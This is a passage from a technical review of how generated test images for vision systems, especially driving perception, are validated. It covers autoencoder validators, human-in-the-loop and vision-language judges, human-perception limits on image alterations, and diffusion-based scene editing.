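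| Averages over generators | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images DAIV accepted | 71% | 70% | 100% |
| Images SelfOracle accepted | 84% | 80% | 100% |
| Images people found valid | 96% | 81% | 88% |
| Valid images that kept the expected label | 79% | 38% | 93% |
| DAIV's agreement with people | 67% | 70% | 88% |
| SelfOracle's agreement with people | 83% | 76% | 88% |

Overall, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people on 78%, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. This seems generous, because people found most of the images valid, and a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them 88% of the time by the same averaging.

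People rejected 95 of the 914 images. DAIV also rejected 40 of these, and SelfOracle rejected 29. Neither rejected any of the 19 invalid handwritten digits or the six invalid photographs. SelfOracle's 29 were all house numbers from DeepJanus, which draws them as black and white outlines. SelfOracle rejected 75 of DeepJanus's 76 house numbers, including 46 that people accepted, so it was almost certainly reacting to the style of the pictures.

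DAIV did worst on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. It accepted all 18 that people rejected and rejected 65 of the 75 that people accepted. Riccio and Tonella attribute DAIV's rejections to the background, which is pure black in the training images but was not in many of the tests. Some of the unrecognisable digits were almost entirely black or white, and DAIV may have accepted them because a nearly blank image is easy to reconstruct.

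On ImageNet-1K, both validators accepted four Sinvad images that people saw as meaningless. Riccio and Tonella suggest that the autoencoders had learned small features, such as edges and textures, from very varied training images and could use them to reconstruct almost any image. This result is the most worrying one for driving images because a badly pasted car is also made of familiar parts.

### A valid picture with the wrong answer

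Neither validator checks whether the expected answer is still correct. Both accepted all 74 Sinvad house-number images on which the human judges agreed. The judges found 67 of these valid, but only about six of the 67 (9%) still showed a 5, the expected digit. The generator had turned the other valid images into different digits. About 68 of the 74 reported failures were therefore false positives.

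Even better image generators can produce valid images that no longer show the original object. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, had 364 people judge tests from three kinds of generator, including diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise. With small changes, a diffusion model produced 86 teddy-bear images that the classifier misread. Both human judges found 79 of them valid, but only 39 still showed a teddy bear. For pizza, 65 of 71 images were valid and still showed pizza. Maryam and colleagues left out distribution-based validators because these ignore label changes.

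### What the two errors cost

When a validator accepts an invalid test, it wastes an engineer's time, and when it rejects a valid one, it can hide a fault without anyone noticing. Dola and colleagues measured low rates of both errors, but they did so on whole collections of unrelated photographs. When Riccio and Tonella used the same type of validator on generated house numbers, it accepted 30 of 70 invalid tests (43%) and rejected 78 of 296 valid ones (26%).

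Suppose a tool reports 1,000 failures, of which 400 come from invalid images and the other 600 are real faults.

| | No validator | Error rates on unrelated photographs | Error rates on generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid tests let through | 400 | 25 | 171 |
| Valid tests thrown away | 0 | 14 | 158 |
| Reports left to examine | 1,000 | 611 | 613 |
| False-positive share | 40% | 4% | 28% |

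The engineer sees about 610 reports in both cases, so cannot tell from that number whether the validator is working. With the error rates from generated tests, more than a quarter of the reports are still false and 158 real faults are missing.

A tester should therefore measure a validator's error rates on tests that made the system fail. A random sample of all tests can appear to contain far fewer invalid ones. In *DILLEMA* (2025), a study of images altered by generative models, people correctly classified 99.7% of a random sample of 300 altered images. Of 100 images that a classifier had misclassified, they judged only 82.7% valid.

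### The overturned lorry

A more basic objection to all validators of this kind is that they estimate how common an image is in the training data. They can therefore reject a conforming image because it is rare, like the lorry lying on its roof, or accept an impossible one because almost all of its parts are ordinary, like a sunny street where one car has no shadow.

A validator can get both of these wrong, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose ordinary street photographs have an average reconstruction error of 0.010 per pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.002 across photographs. The threshold is 0.016, and an unfamiliar region has five times the usual error.

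- A floating car covers 1% of the picture. The average error rises to 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 0.050 = 0.0104, which is well within the normal range, so the validator accepts the image.
- An overturned lorry covers 20% of the picture. The average rises to 0.80 × 0.010 + 0.20 × 0.050 = 0.018, and the validator rejects the image.

The rejected image matters more for safety because a system trained without images of overturned lorries is more likely to misidentify one. Finding such gaps is a main reason for making novel tests.

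Experiments support both halves of the objection. SelfOracle rejected 46 acceptable images of house numbers because they looked unusual, and DeepRoad's input check rejected every genuine photograph of heavy rain. Conversely, Dola and colleagues warn that an autoencoder trained on photographs of animals and vehicles can assign a higher probability to images of house numbers than to its own training images. They avoided the problem by choosing datasets in which it doesn't occur, but a company testing a car cannot choose its data that way.

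One defense of these validators is that a network's accuracy is not guaranteed outside its training distribution. Dola and colleagues make this point and add that failures there take up engineers' time while revealing little about what the network was built to do. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), which reviews several methods of this kind, says they find more meaningful faults but do not guarantee safety.

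The argument that failures don't count on inputs unlike the training data is convincing for a digit reader, which is not at fault if it misreads a shoe. It's much less convincing for a car, because its developers don't decide what lies on the road. If the car hits an overturned lorry, it hardly matters that the training data contained none.

Dola and colleagues also suggest a stronger defence, which is to build the validator into the product. Zhang and colleagues intended DeepRoad's input check to be used this way. The system would then return an error for an unfamiliar image, so the network's label for that image would matter less.

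The rejected tests can still help test the built-in check, which Dola and colleagues say should be tested on a wider range of inputs. The overturned lorry therefore remains a useful test, with "unfamiliar" as the expected answer.

The defence also works only if the car has such a check and false alarms are rare. At ten images a second, a check that rejected 2.4% of ordinary images, as the one for house numbers did, would raise a false alarm about every four seconds. SelfOracle's setting of 0.01% would raise one about every 17 minutes, but a more tolerant threshold also lets more unfamiliar scenes through.

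If a car has no built-in check, the objection seems to rule out discarding tests automatically. A familiarity score can still help to sort the tests. An engineer could start with the familiar failures, which are more likely to matter in ordinary driving, and then check a sample of the unfamiliar ones for hazards such as overturned lorries.

### Learning from human verdicts

A validator can also learn directly from people's decisions. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents HiL-TV, which compares each altered image with its original. It calculates 13 scores for the pair, including differences in pixels and texture, differences in the output of a segmentation network, and an autoencoder's reconstruction error. A small classifier then learns from these scores which pairs people accept. It leaves low-confidence pairs undecided, a person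 labels some of them, and the classifier is retrained.

The main experiment used photographs of power equipment in South Korea. An industrial partner had altered them with a diffusion model to show rain, fog and snow, because it wanted to know whether its fault detector would work in Canada. Two reviewers rejected images with distortions, unnatural light or invented objects. This is closer to a test of conformity than asking people whether they recognise a digit. A valid image also had to keep its label, so the partner's experts then checked, for example, that a cracked insulator was still cracked. The reviewers' agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ghobari and colleagues dropped the disputed images, about 13% of the total, which probably made the validator's task easier.

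HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the images and 99% when they labelled 43%. These figures count the human labels as correct. The program was right on about 95% and 98% of the images it decided alone, which is still very good given that only 54% of the images were valid. In a separate comparison with equal human effort, using several scores improved accuracy by an average of 15% over an autoencoder's error alone, and asking people about uncertain cases added another 7.5%.

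The amount of labelling is manageable. In the setting that requires less of it, people would label about 1,270 images, which takes less than 11 hours at 30 seconds each. The results were weaker on a public collection of tiny photographs, where people had to label 49% of the images to reach 96%.

HiL-TV partly answers the objection about the lorry, because it sends low-confidence cases to people, who can accept an unusual scene. But a classifier trained on added snow could misjudge a pasted lorry with high confidence, and no person would then check it, so each new kind of edit needs its own human verdicts.

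### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words, so a tester can ask it whether a scene is possible. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) uses two such models to assess whether a driving image "could plausibly have been captured by a real vehicle-mounted camera". This nearly defines a conforming input. However, the final question is whether a driver would plausibly encounter this exact scene, which may lead the models to reject anything rare.

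*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence from software testing. It alters both the picture and the text given to a vision-language model, in tasks such as answering questions about images. A second model, given the original input and its correct answer, judges whether that answer still holds for the altered input. It does this before it is given the tested system's reply, so a plausible wrong reply cannot influence the judgment. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the suspected failures, and human labels supported between 88.8% and 94.6% of those it confirmed.

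With 1,000 suspected failures, the judge would therefore confirm 817, of which about 44 to 92 would be false. It would reject the other 183, but the precision figures don't show how many of those were real failures. Unlike autoencoders, the judge checks the expected answer as well as how the picture looks.

A model's agreement with human judges depends greatly on how the tester asks the question. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, compared a model's answers with people's on 365 pass-or-fail questions about generated pictures and found 95.3% agreement. On 117 questions that called for evidence from the picture, agreement was 68.4% when the model was asked directly and 91.5% when it had to base its answer on that evidence.

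Several judges may agree with one another and still all be wrong, so a unanimous panel of models is no substitute for a human check. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) illustrates this, although it has little to do with conformity. Models compared how strongly pairs of images expressed certain values. Their agreement with each other was 0.55, but the best model's agreement with the human majority was only 0.30. The task was hard, as people also agreed with each other at only 0.30.

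Automatic validators are particularly weak at judging small visual flaws. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a model's overall ratings of generated pictures matched people's about as well as people matched each other. But the model was too lenient about flaws such as glitches at boundaries, which pasted cars tend to have. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people rate photographs altered by six methods to fool classifiers. People noticed the changes from all six, while OpenAI's GPT-4o detected them consistently for only four.

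In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) tested three models as judges of edited driving photographs. They used six methods to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear daytime scenes, and asked the models whether each result looked real and kept the content of the scene. They also showed the models genuine photographs of each condition, which gives an estimate of how many valid tests the models would reject. The models rejected 8.3% of the genuine snow photographs, 6.7% of the rain, 0.8% of the fog and none of the night scenes. Some of the rejected photographs may have shown very light rain or snow, or been mislabelled.

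Ruck and colleagues could not make a similar estimate for invalid tests that the judges let through, because they had no human verdicts on the altered images. The judges applied different standards. Google's Gemini accepted 99.4% of the genuine photographs but only 44% of the altered ones, while Anthropic's Claude accepted 76% of the altered ones and GPT-4o 72%. Gemini may have detected flaws that the others missed. But the judges received each altered image with its original and each genuine photograph alone, so Gemini may also have been stricter when it had an image for comparison.

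Ruck and colleagues also used the features of two image-recognition networks to measure how far the altered images were from genuine ones. For night scenes, these distances conflicted sharply with the human judgements. Every method's images were at least 65 times as far from the reference data as genuine night photographs were, yet the judges accepted 96% of the images from the two best methods. Ruck and colleagues think the distance mostly reflects overall colour and brightness, and their own inspection of the images supported the judges. That is plausible, but independent viewers need to confirm it.

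Some developers already rely on such judges without any human check. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), a system for generating driving videos, discards any video in which a vision-language model reports a visible flaw. This may be acceptable for training data, where losing a few good videos does little harm, but it's riskier for tests, where a discarded video might have exposed a fault.

*Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that check the quality of medical scans, recommends testing a judge on cases with known answers and reporting missed defects and false refusals separately. It also found that a model could abandon a correct verdict after seeing contradictory file information. A model that judges test images for driving systems might be similarly swayed if the tester told it that an edit had succeeded. The cases used to test it should include real photographs of rare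 events, such as overturned lorries, because ordinary street scenes cannot show whether it mistakes rare events for impossible ones.

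## Human eyesight as the limit of a fair test

If a tester blurs a photograph so heavily that nobody can tell it shows a car, a system that misses the car is hardly at fault. Testers therefore need a limit on how strongly they alter images. Tian and colleagues based theirs on the driving model's own error, and Lambertenghi and colleagues relied on their own eyesight. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) proposed basing it on what people in general can see, so that a failure counts against the system only if people can still interpret the altered image.

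Hu and colleagues meant this as a minimum, since nobody can write down everything a pedestrian detector should do. Each requirement is a metamorphic relation with a limit on the strength of the alteration. It precisely defines the alteration, the range of strengths that leaves human perception intact, and a rule for each output. For example, if an alteration moves a pedestrian sideways, the detector's box should move by the same amount, while the box's size, its class and the set of detected objects stay the same.

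In 2020 the limit was set using the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR), a formula that estimates whether a person would notice a change. By this measure, random noise with a variance of up to 0.067 was invisible in one street photograph. At a variance of 0.001, the object detector YOLOv4 mistook a sign for a traffic light and detected a car that it had missed in the original. Both differences break the requirement that detections stay the same, although detecting the car was an improvement.

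The noise variance of 0.067 is hard to believe. Hu and colleagues do not state the scale, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise would typically change a pixel by 0.26, about a quarter of the full range, and the grain would be obvious. On the other common scale, from 0 to 255, noise with a variance of 0.001 would normally be lost in rounding. The formula therefore needed checking against real viewers.

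### A scale for visual change

Hu, Marsso and colleagues ran that experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022). They first needed a common measure of how strongly an image had been changed, because the same setting can have opposite effects, as when brightening hides objects in a bright photograph but reveals them in a dark one.

Their measure uses visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the information a person could get from the original is still there in the altered image. VIF is 1 for an unchanged image and above 1 if the alteration improved it. The visual change Δv is then:

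- Δv = 0 if VSNR classes the change as invisible or VIF is above 1
- Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

Artificial frost with a Δv of 0.005 barely shows. At 0.71 people can still recognise what is behind it, and at 0.96 they cannot.

Hu and colleagues chose alterations using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision, from the light source to the camera. Two public software libraries offered 50 alterations. Of these, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of those 45 came in a continuous range of strengths. They kept one alteration per hazard, which left eight.

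### What people could still recognise

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise, and then chose "car" or "not car". For each alteration, Hu and colleagues made 1,000 altered photographs and had five people judge each one. This gave 40,000 answers for the altered photographs and 40,000 for the originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

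Hu and colleagues sorted the answers by Δv, divided the scale into equal intervals and smoothed the results. They set one limit where people were significantly less accurate than on the originals, and another where people changed their answers significantly more often than under the mildest alterations. The table gives both limits for photographs from ImageNet.

| Alteration | Δv limit for correct answers | Δv limit for unchanged answers |
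|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour-channel shift | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Elsewhere, Hu and colleagues give the brightness limits as 0.80 and 0.86. Under contrast changes, people's accuracy stayed steady up to 0.77, but their individual answers became less stable from 0.28. This can happen if about as many viewers switch from wrong answers to right ones as from right to wrong.

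The limits depend on the photographs. For CIFAR-10, whose tiny images already look blurred, the limit for correct answers was 0.61 for frost and 0.60 for JPEG compression. A team testing driving cameras would therefore need its own experiment. Within one collection, Hu and colleagues found that a random 60% of the images gave much the same curves as the full set. That is weak evidence that the limits apply to new images, because the full set included that 60%.

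The limits also depend on how many people take part, because a small experiment can detect only a large drop in accuracy. Suppose people recognise 95% of the originals. With 250 answers in an interval, accuracy has to fall to about 92% before the drop is significant, and with 25 answers it has to fall to 84%. A smaller experiment therefore tends to give a wider range, so more failures count against the system.

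### The two requirements

Let t_c be the limit for correct answers and t_p the limit for unchanged answers.

- **Correctness preservation:** m(Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m₀, where m is the system's accuracy on altered images within the limit and m₀ is its accuracy on the originals.
- **Prediction preservation:** s(Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s₀, where s is the share of altered images that get the same answer as their originals, and s₀ is that share for the mildest alterations. For people, Hu and colleagues took the mildest 5%.

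Unlike checking predictions, checking correctness requires ground truth. For other tasks, a tester can replace accuracy with a suitable score, such as intersection over union for pixel labelling.

A classifier can preserve correctness without preserving its predictions, as a small example from Hu and colleagues shows. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, recognised the car in one of three original photographs and in two of six versions with altered brightness. Its accuracy was one third both times, so it preserved correctness even though it was usually wrong. It did not preserve its predictions, because one of the six answers differed from the answer for the original photograph, while none of the answers for the three mildest versions did.

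Both requirements concern averages, so a single wrong answer within the limits doesn't violate either. People also make some mistakes within those limits. A tester who counts individual failures can still use the limits to filter out every failure on an image altered more strongly than people can tolerate.

### Estimating reliability

Hu and colleagues call the system's shortfall its reliability distance. For correctness this is

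d = m₀ − m(Δv ≤ t_c)

and for predictions it is s₀ − s(Δv ≤ t_p). The aim is a distance of zero or less. They estimate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeated samples from the same images to see how much the result varies. In their example, they drew 200 batches of 50 photographs, altered each photograph at a random strength within the limit, and ran the model on both versions. If d̂ is the estimated distance and σ its standard deviation, the model meets the requirement with 95% confidence when

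d̂ + 1.645σ ≤ 0

For ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, d̂ was 0.0045 and σ was 0.0061. This makes d̂ + 1.645σ equal to 0.0145, so the model did not meet the correctness requirement. But d̂ is smaller than one standard deviation, so the result doesn't show that noise harmed the model. With the same σ, ResNet50 would have needed to score a full percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, which was impossible because it was already right on 99.5% of the originals.

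Larger batches would reduce σ. So, probably, would calculating the difference within each batch, since the two scores come from the same photographs.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. For the ImageNet models, this is weak evidence of a fault, because most of the shortfalls were half a percentage point or less. Some CIFAR-10 models had much larger shortfalls. For example, the accuracy of one called RLAT fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that people could tolerate.

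Checking whether models preserved their predictions also revealed problems that accuracy did not show. Under JPEG compression, RLATAugMixNoJSD ranked second of seven models on both a standard benchmark and correctness, but last on prediction preservation. It preserved 93.7% of its predictions within the human limit, compared with 99.9% under the mildest compression.

### One car at three levels of blur

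Suppose ResNet50 recognises a car in a sharp photograph and misses it in three blurred copies.

| Δv of the copy | Counts as a wrong answer (limit 0.98) | Counts as a changed answer (limit 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.96 | Yes | No |
| 0.985 | No | No |

The last row describes a real case. Hu and colleagues show a car blurred to 0.985 that ResNet50 labelled a European salamander. They write that people have no trouble recognising the car, but the blur is over their own limit of 0.98, so the failure doesn't count.

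This is probably because the limit is an average over many photographs, and this car is easier to recognise than most. Images can vary greatly in difficulty. In *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a study of pictures with competing visual content, people chose the right answer from ten options about 70% of the time, but every answer was correct for 188 of the 500 images and every answer was wrong for 31.

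In street scenes, the average could just as easily allow too much distortion. Δv is computed over the whole photograph, while a distant pedestrian may cover only a tenth of a percent of it. Blur that leaves a large car recognisable can erase the pedestrian. If the detector then misses the pedestrian, the test reports a false positive, because no person could have seen the pedestrian either. Testers could reduce this problem by measuring separate limits for objects of different sizes.

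### From recognising a car to finding it

Naming the main object in a photograph is easier than finding every object in a street. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method to object detection by splitting it into two steps:

precision of detection = precision of location × precision of class, given the location

If 80% of a detector's boxes are in the right place and 90% of those have the right class, its precision is 72%. People can locate and classify objects in separate steps, each with its own time limit. A system that meets the requirements for both steps also meets the one for detection as a whole, though a system could meet the overall requirement while failing one of the other two.

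Scoring location and class separately also helps explain failures. Two models for detecting people had the same average precision, 0.39. The first scored 0.77 out of 1 for meeting the location requirement and 0.84 for the class requirement, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. The second model is better at finding people under these alterations but worse at recognising them as people, which an overall score would not show. The human experiments covered only frost and brightness, according to *Human Experiment*, a web page that accompanies the study.

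### When a car needs to see more than people do

Under the human standard, a system is not at fault for missing a cyclist whom fog hides from every human driver, but the car can still hit that cyclist. Hu and colleagues can reply that their standard is only a minimum and that a manufacturer may demand more, which is fair as long as nobody takes the excused failures as evidence of safety. In fog that thick, the car should at least detect that its view is blocked and slow down.

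Software can already do better than people on some strongly altered images. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared 7,718 people with 21 models on 14 alterations and 16 object categories. It measured accuracy over the whole range of Δv instead of stopping at a limit. No model matched people over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. But under Gaussian noise, the three best models were more accurate than people once Δv exceeded 0.85. Models have improved since, so their advantage may now be wider. If a tester discards every failure on images beyond human ability, the remaining tests cannot show which of two systems is more accurate on those images.

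Hu and colleagues also consider the opposite complaint, that human performance is too hard to match. They keep the standard because Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that such comparisons should put both sides under similar constraints. They showed each picture so briefly for the same reason. Equal constraints make sense in a study of how vision works, but drivers can look at the road for longer than a fifth of a second and see things move, so the measured limits may excuse failures on images that any driver could interpret.

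Showing that a perception system matches human performance doesn't establish that the car is safe enough, either. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) points out that Hu and colleagues do not explain how to derive their requirements from the whole system's safety objectives. A perception system could be as reliable as people in frost and still miss more pedestrians than those objectives allow.

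### Laser scans have no natural viewer

People do not sense the world through laser pulses, so a human limit for LiDAR has to come from people looking at point clouds on a screen. For *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), 12 experienced annotators relabelled five recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company, three times. Their boxes had an average IoU of about 81% in three dimensions and 88% from above. Moving the box around a 4-metre car forward by about 26 centimetres gives the same 88%. This is a rough minimum for the tester's tolerance, since a smaller one would fail careful human annotators.

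Human eyesight is less useful as a standard for what a system should detect, because software can outperform human annotators. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) describes a detector that scored 5.79 points higher than people in average precision when a box needed an IoU of at least 0.8 to count as correct. Annotators also disagreed about difficult vehicles. *DetZero* (2023) reports another detector that outperformed the average human labels.

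Neither result shows that a moving car can do the same. Both detectors work offline with long recordings, including scans made after the moment in question, while the human labels in the comparison came from single scans. But the results do show that a scan can contain evidence of an object that annotators miss. For LiDAR, a limit based on the sensor, such as a minimum number of visible points, seems easier to defend than one based on eyesight.

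### Legible but impossible

People can easily recognise a car that floats above the road or has no shadow, so a limit based on human eyesight keeps the expected answer correct but doesn't ensure that the image is realistic. Under this limit, failing to detect the car ahead in uniform haze would also count as an error, as long as people could still recognise the car.

Hu and colleagues partly address this by linking every alteration to a hazard that can occur, but an alteration can still depict a real hazard unrealistically. They could also argue that a system should recognise whatever people recognise, even in an impossible image. That may be a reasonable goal for a general image classifier, but in a driving test, a failure caused by an impossible image is still a probable false positive, however clear the image is to people.

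The method also cannot set limits for many of the alterations that produce impossible scenes. VIF works for changes to pixels, such as blur, noise and contrast, but Shen and colleagues note that geometric changes need a different measure. The method therefore does not cover rotation and shearing, both of which DeepTest uses, and Δv cannot be used to judge whether a pasted car is the right size.

For weather, a tester could combine the human limit with a physical model. They could use distance-based haze like that of Pezzementi and colleagues, and test how thick it can get before people stop seeing a pedestrian at 50 metres.

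## Driving images made by generative models

A tester can now change a photograph of a recorded street scene by giving a generative model a request such as "make it rainy." The objects the model adds usually have shadows and natural edges, so the results avoid the most obvious faults of images with pasted-in cars. However, the model may also alter things the tester didn't ask it to change, and a reviewer who sees only the new image may have no reason to suspect that this happened.

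### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

Most of these tools use a diffusion model, which normally starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written description. To edit a photograph, it can start from the photograph with some noise added. Adding more noise means the result can match the description more closely, but it also destroys more of the original. The model replaces the lost detail with whatever usually appears in such a place.

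A distant lane marking may be only a few pixels wide. The noise can erase it, and the model may then draw a solid line where there was a dashed one, or no line at all. The model may also turn a small parked car into a hedge. If the tester keeps the old labels, a system that correctly reports no car there fails the test, even though the image shows a plausible scene.

One precaution is inpainting, in which the model repaints only a region that the tester has marked. In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) protected a car this way and had a diffusion model repaint everything around it, steering each step towards images that an object detector would misread. The detector failed on 6.58% of the resulting images by missing the car, misclassifying it or reporting objects that weren't there, including an aeroplane. Some of the images had uneven road markings or unnatural objects.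 Protecting the car can also introduce a flaw, because a car photographed by day keeps its daylight colours when the model paints a night scene around it.

Zarei and colleagues argue that the pictures that caused failures were not much less realistic than the others, because the two groups scored about the same on several measures of image similarity. But those measures compared each picture with the original photograph, not with real streets. The comparison also covered only 76 pictures, and only five of them (6.58%) caused failures, which is too few to reveal anything but a very large difference.

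Generators may be least reliable on the rare scenes that testers most want. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, attributes some unrealistic images to a shortage of real training photographs taken in rare conditions. A model trained on thousands of images of parked lorries but none of overturned ones will probably draw an overturned lorry badly.

### Alignment, faithfulness and validity

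Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?*, judged edited images on three separate questions:

- **Alignment:** did the requested change take place?
- **Faithfulness:** did everything else stay as it was?
- **Validity:** is the picture as a whole realistic?

Validity in this sense is close to conformity. An unfaithful edit can make the expected answer wrong, as with the car that became a hedge. The effect of poor alignment depends on the metamorphic relation. If the answer should stay the same and the model returns the photograph unchanged, the system passes without being tested on the intended edit. If the answer should change, poor alignment can cause a false positive. For example, if the model was meant to add a red light and didn't, the car fails the test for driving on, although there is no light to stop for.

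The study covered ten kinds of edit and four tools that combined a language model with a diffusion model. Twenty doctoral students scored the results from 0 to 5. Two students scored each kind of edit on 50 photographs. The table gives the average scores for adding snow to street photographs from Cityscapes. The first row is for an older adversarial network, the type of generator that DeepRoad used.

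| Tool | Alignment | Faithfulness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial network | 4.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4V | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| CogVLM | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

InstructPix2Pix scored nearly perfectly on faithfulness and validity because it usually returned the photograph without adding snow. It would have ranked first if the students had been asked only whether the pictures looked real. The adversarial network did add snow, but its faithfulness score was 0.2, which supports what DeepRoad warned, that such a generator may leave out trees or cars.

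Automatic measures did not separate the tools the way human raters did. For the request to dress a dog in clothes, people rated GPT-4V highest for alignment (2.3) and InstructPix2Pix lowest (0.7). A widely used network that compares pictures with descriptions gave them 0.49 and 0.50.

These scores are now out of date. None of the four tools could turn a picture upside down on request, and by March 2026 Ruck and colleagues were testing much newer editors, such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Flux Kontext. But separating the three questions is still useful. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) likewise has people judge separately whether an image keeps its label and how real it looks, and it counts how often they are unsure about the label.

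### Comparing the road before and after

*AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) writes the requirement as a formula: V(x′, c) must be true for the edited image x′ and every condition c under which the car is meant to operate. The difficult part is writing V. If V is false for any of these conditions, the program generates another image.

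Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, built a check of this kind for roads. Their source images come from driving simulators, so the study is evidence about diffusion edits and ways to check them, and only indirectly about tests made from real recordings. They wanted to test lane-keeping systems in surroundings that the simulators don't offer, such as deserts and dust storms, and they compared three ways of editing:

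- **Instruction-editing** gives InstructPix2Pix the picture and a request, and it may alter anything.
- **Inpainting** keeps the pixels of the road and repaints the rest.
- **Inpainting with refinement** then adds noise to the whole picture and removes it again, so that the road and its new surroundings match better. The outlines in the original picture guide this step.

The simulator supplied an exact outline of the road for the inpainting. With a recorded photograph, the tester would need to get that outline from human annotations or another network's estimate.

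The validator uses a segmentation network to mark the road in the original image and the edited one, then scores how well the two shapes match, from 0 to 1. It discards the edited image if the score is below 0.9. In one example, the original road ran straight ahead and the edited one turned left. The validator was right to reject the edited image, because a system that correctly followed the new bend would have seemed to steer wrongly.

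Comparing road shapes does not reveal changes to lane markings, because they lie inside the road and the model can move or delete one without changing the road's outline. For tests in a simulated town, Baresi and colleagues also compared the shapes of vehicles, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights, but this check can still miss the loss of a small object. Suppose a picture contains a nearby car of 10,000 pixels and a distant one of 500, and the score works like intersection over union. If the model deletes the distant car, the vehicle score is 10,000/10,500, or 0.95, and the picture passes.

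In the town tests with edited images, the driving system ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles, none of which happened with the original images. A traffic light has the same outline whether it is red or green, so an edit could keep the outline but change the colour. If that happened, the system may have responded correctly to the colour in the edited image while the simulator recorded an offence.

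*HorizonWeaver* (2026), a tool for editing driving scenes, checks individual objects more closely. After removing an object, it uses a vision-language model to check whether anything of that class is still visible in the edited area, and it compares the edges in the image before and after the edit. These checks help with objects the tool edited on purpose, but detecting a car that vanished by accident elsewhere in the image would require checking the whole scene.

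### What the 3% measures

Baresi and colleagues report that their validator had 3% false positives. The figure comes from a survey in which people looked at 108 pairs of original and edited images and said whether both showed the same road. The validator had accepted half of the pairs. At least two thirds of the participants gave the same answer on 87 of the 108 pairs.

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
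|---|---|---|
| **Validator accepted** | 48 | 3 |
| **Validator rejected** | 16 | 20 |

The false positives are the three images that the validator wrongly accepted, and 3% is their share of all 87 pairs. The survey did not involve a driving system, so the figure is not a share of reported failures. Other ratios from the same table are more useful to a tester. Of the 51 images that the validator accepted, 6% showed a different road. The validator accepted 13% of the images with a changed road and rejected 25% of those with the same road. All these figures exclude the 21 pairs on which people disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

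### The least realistic edits produced the most failures

Edited images made four lane-keeping systems leave the lane or hit something 600 times in 108 simulated runs. Totaling the results by editing method shows which methods produced these failures.

| Way of editing | Images the validator rejected | Realism according to people | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | about 48% | Lowest | 411 |
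| Inpainting | under 1% | Middle | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | Highest | 92 |

More than two thirds of the failures came from the least realistic images. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that these images may mislead the systems even though they passed the validator. Their other explanation is that instruction-editing produced scenes further from the training data. They measured this distance by an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which was 0.218 for the most unfamiliar instruction-edited scenes, compared with 0.078 and 0.082 for the other two methods. But this error can rise either because a scene is novel or because it is badly drawn, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

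The images given to the driving systems may also have contained faults that people in the survey never saw. A diffusion model needed between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image, which is too slow for a simulated drive, so Baresi and colleagues trained faster networks to imitate each edit in about 12 milliseconds. The 108 runs seem to have used these faster networks, while the people in the survey judged images from the diffusion models.

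When the team retrained the driving systems with edited images, failures in the simulator's own weather fell by 35.2% on average, so at least some of the images were useful. Because the simulator had rendered that weather separately, the improvement wasn't limited to the generator's style. The retraining result doesn't show how many of the 411 failures were real.

### Tests written from traffic rules

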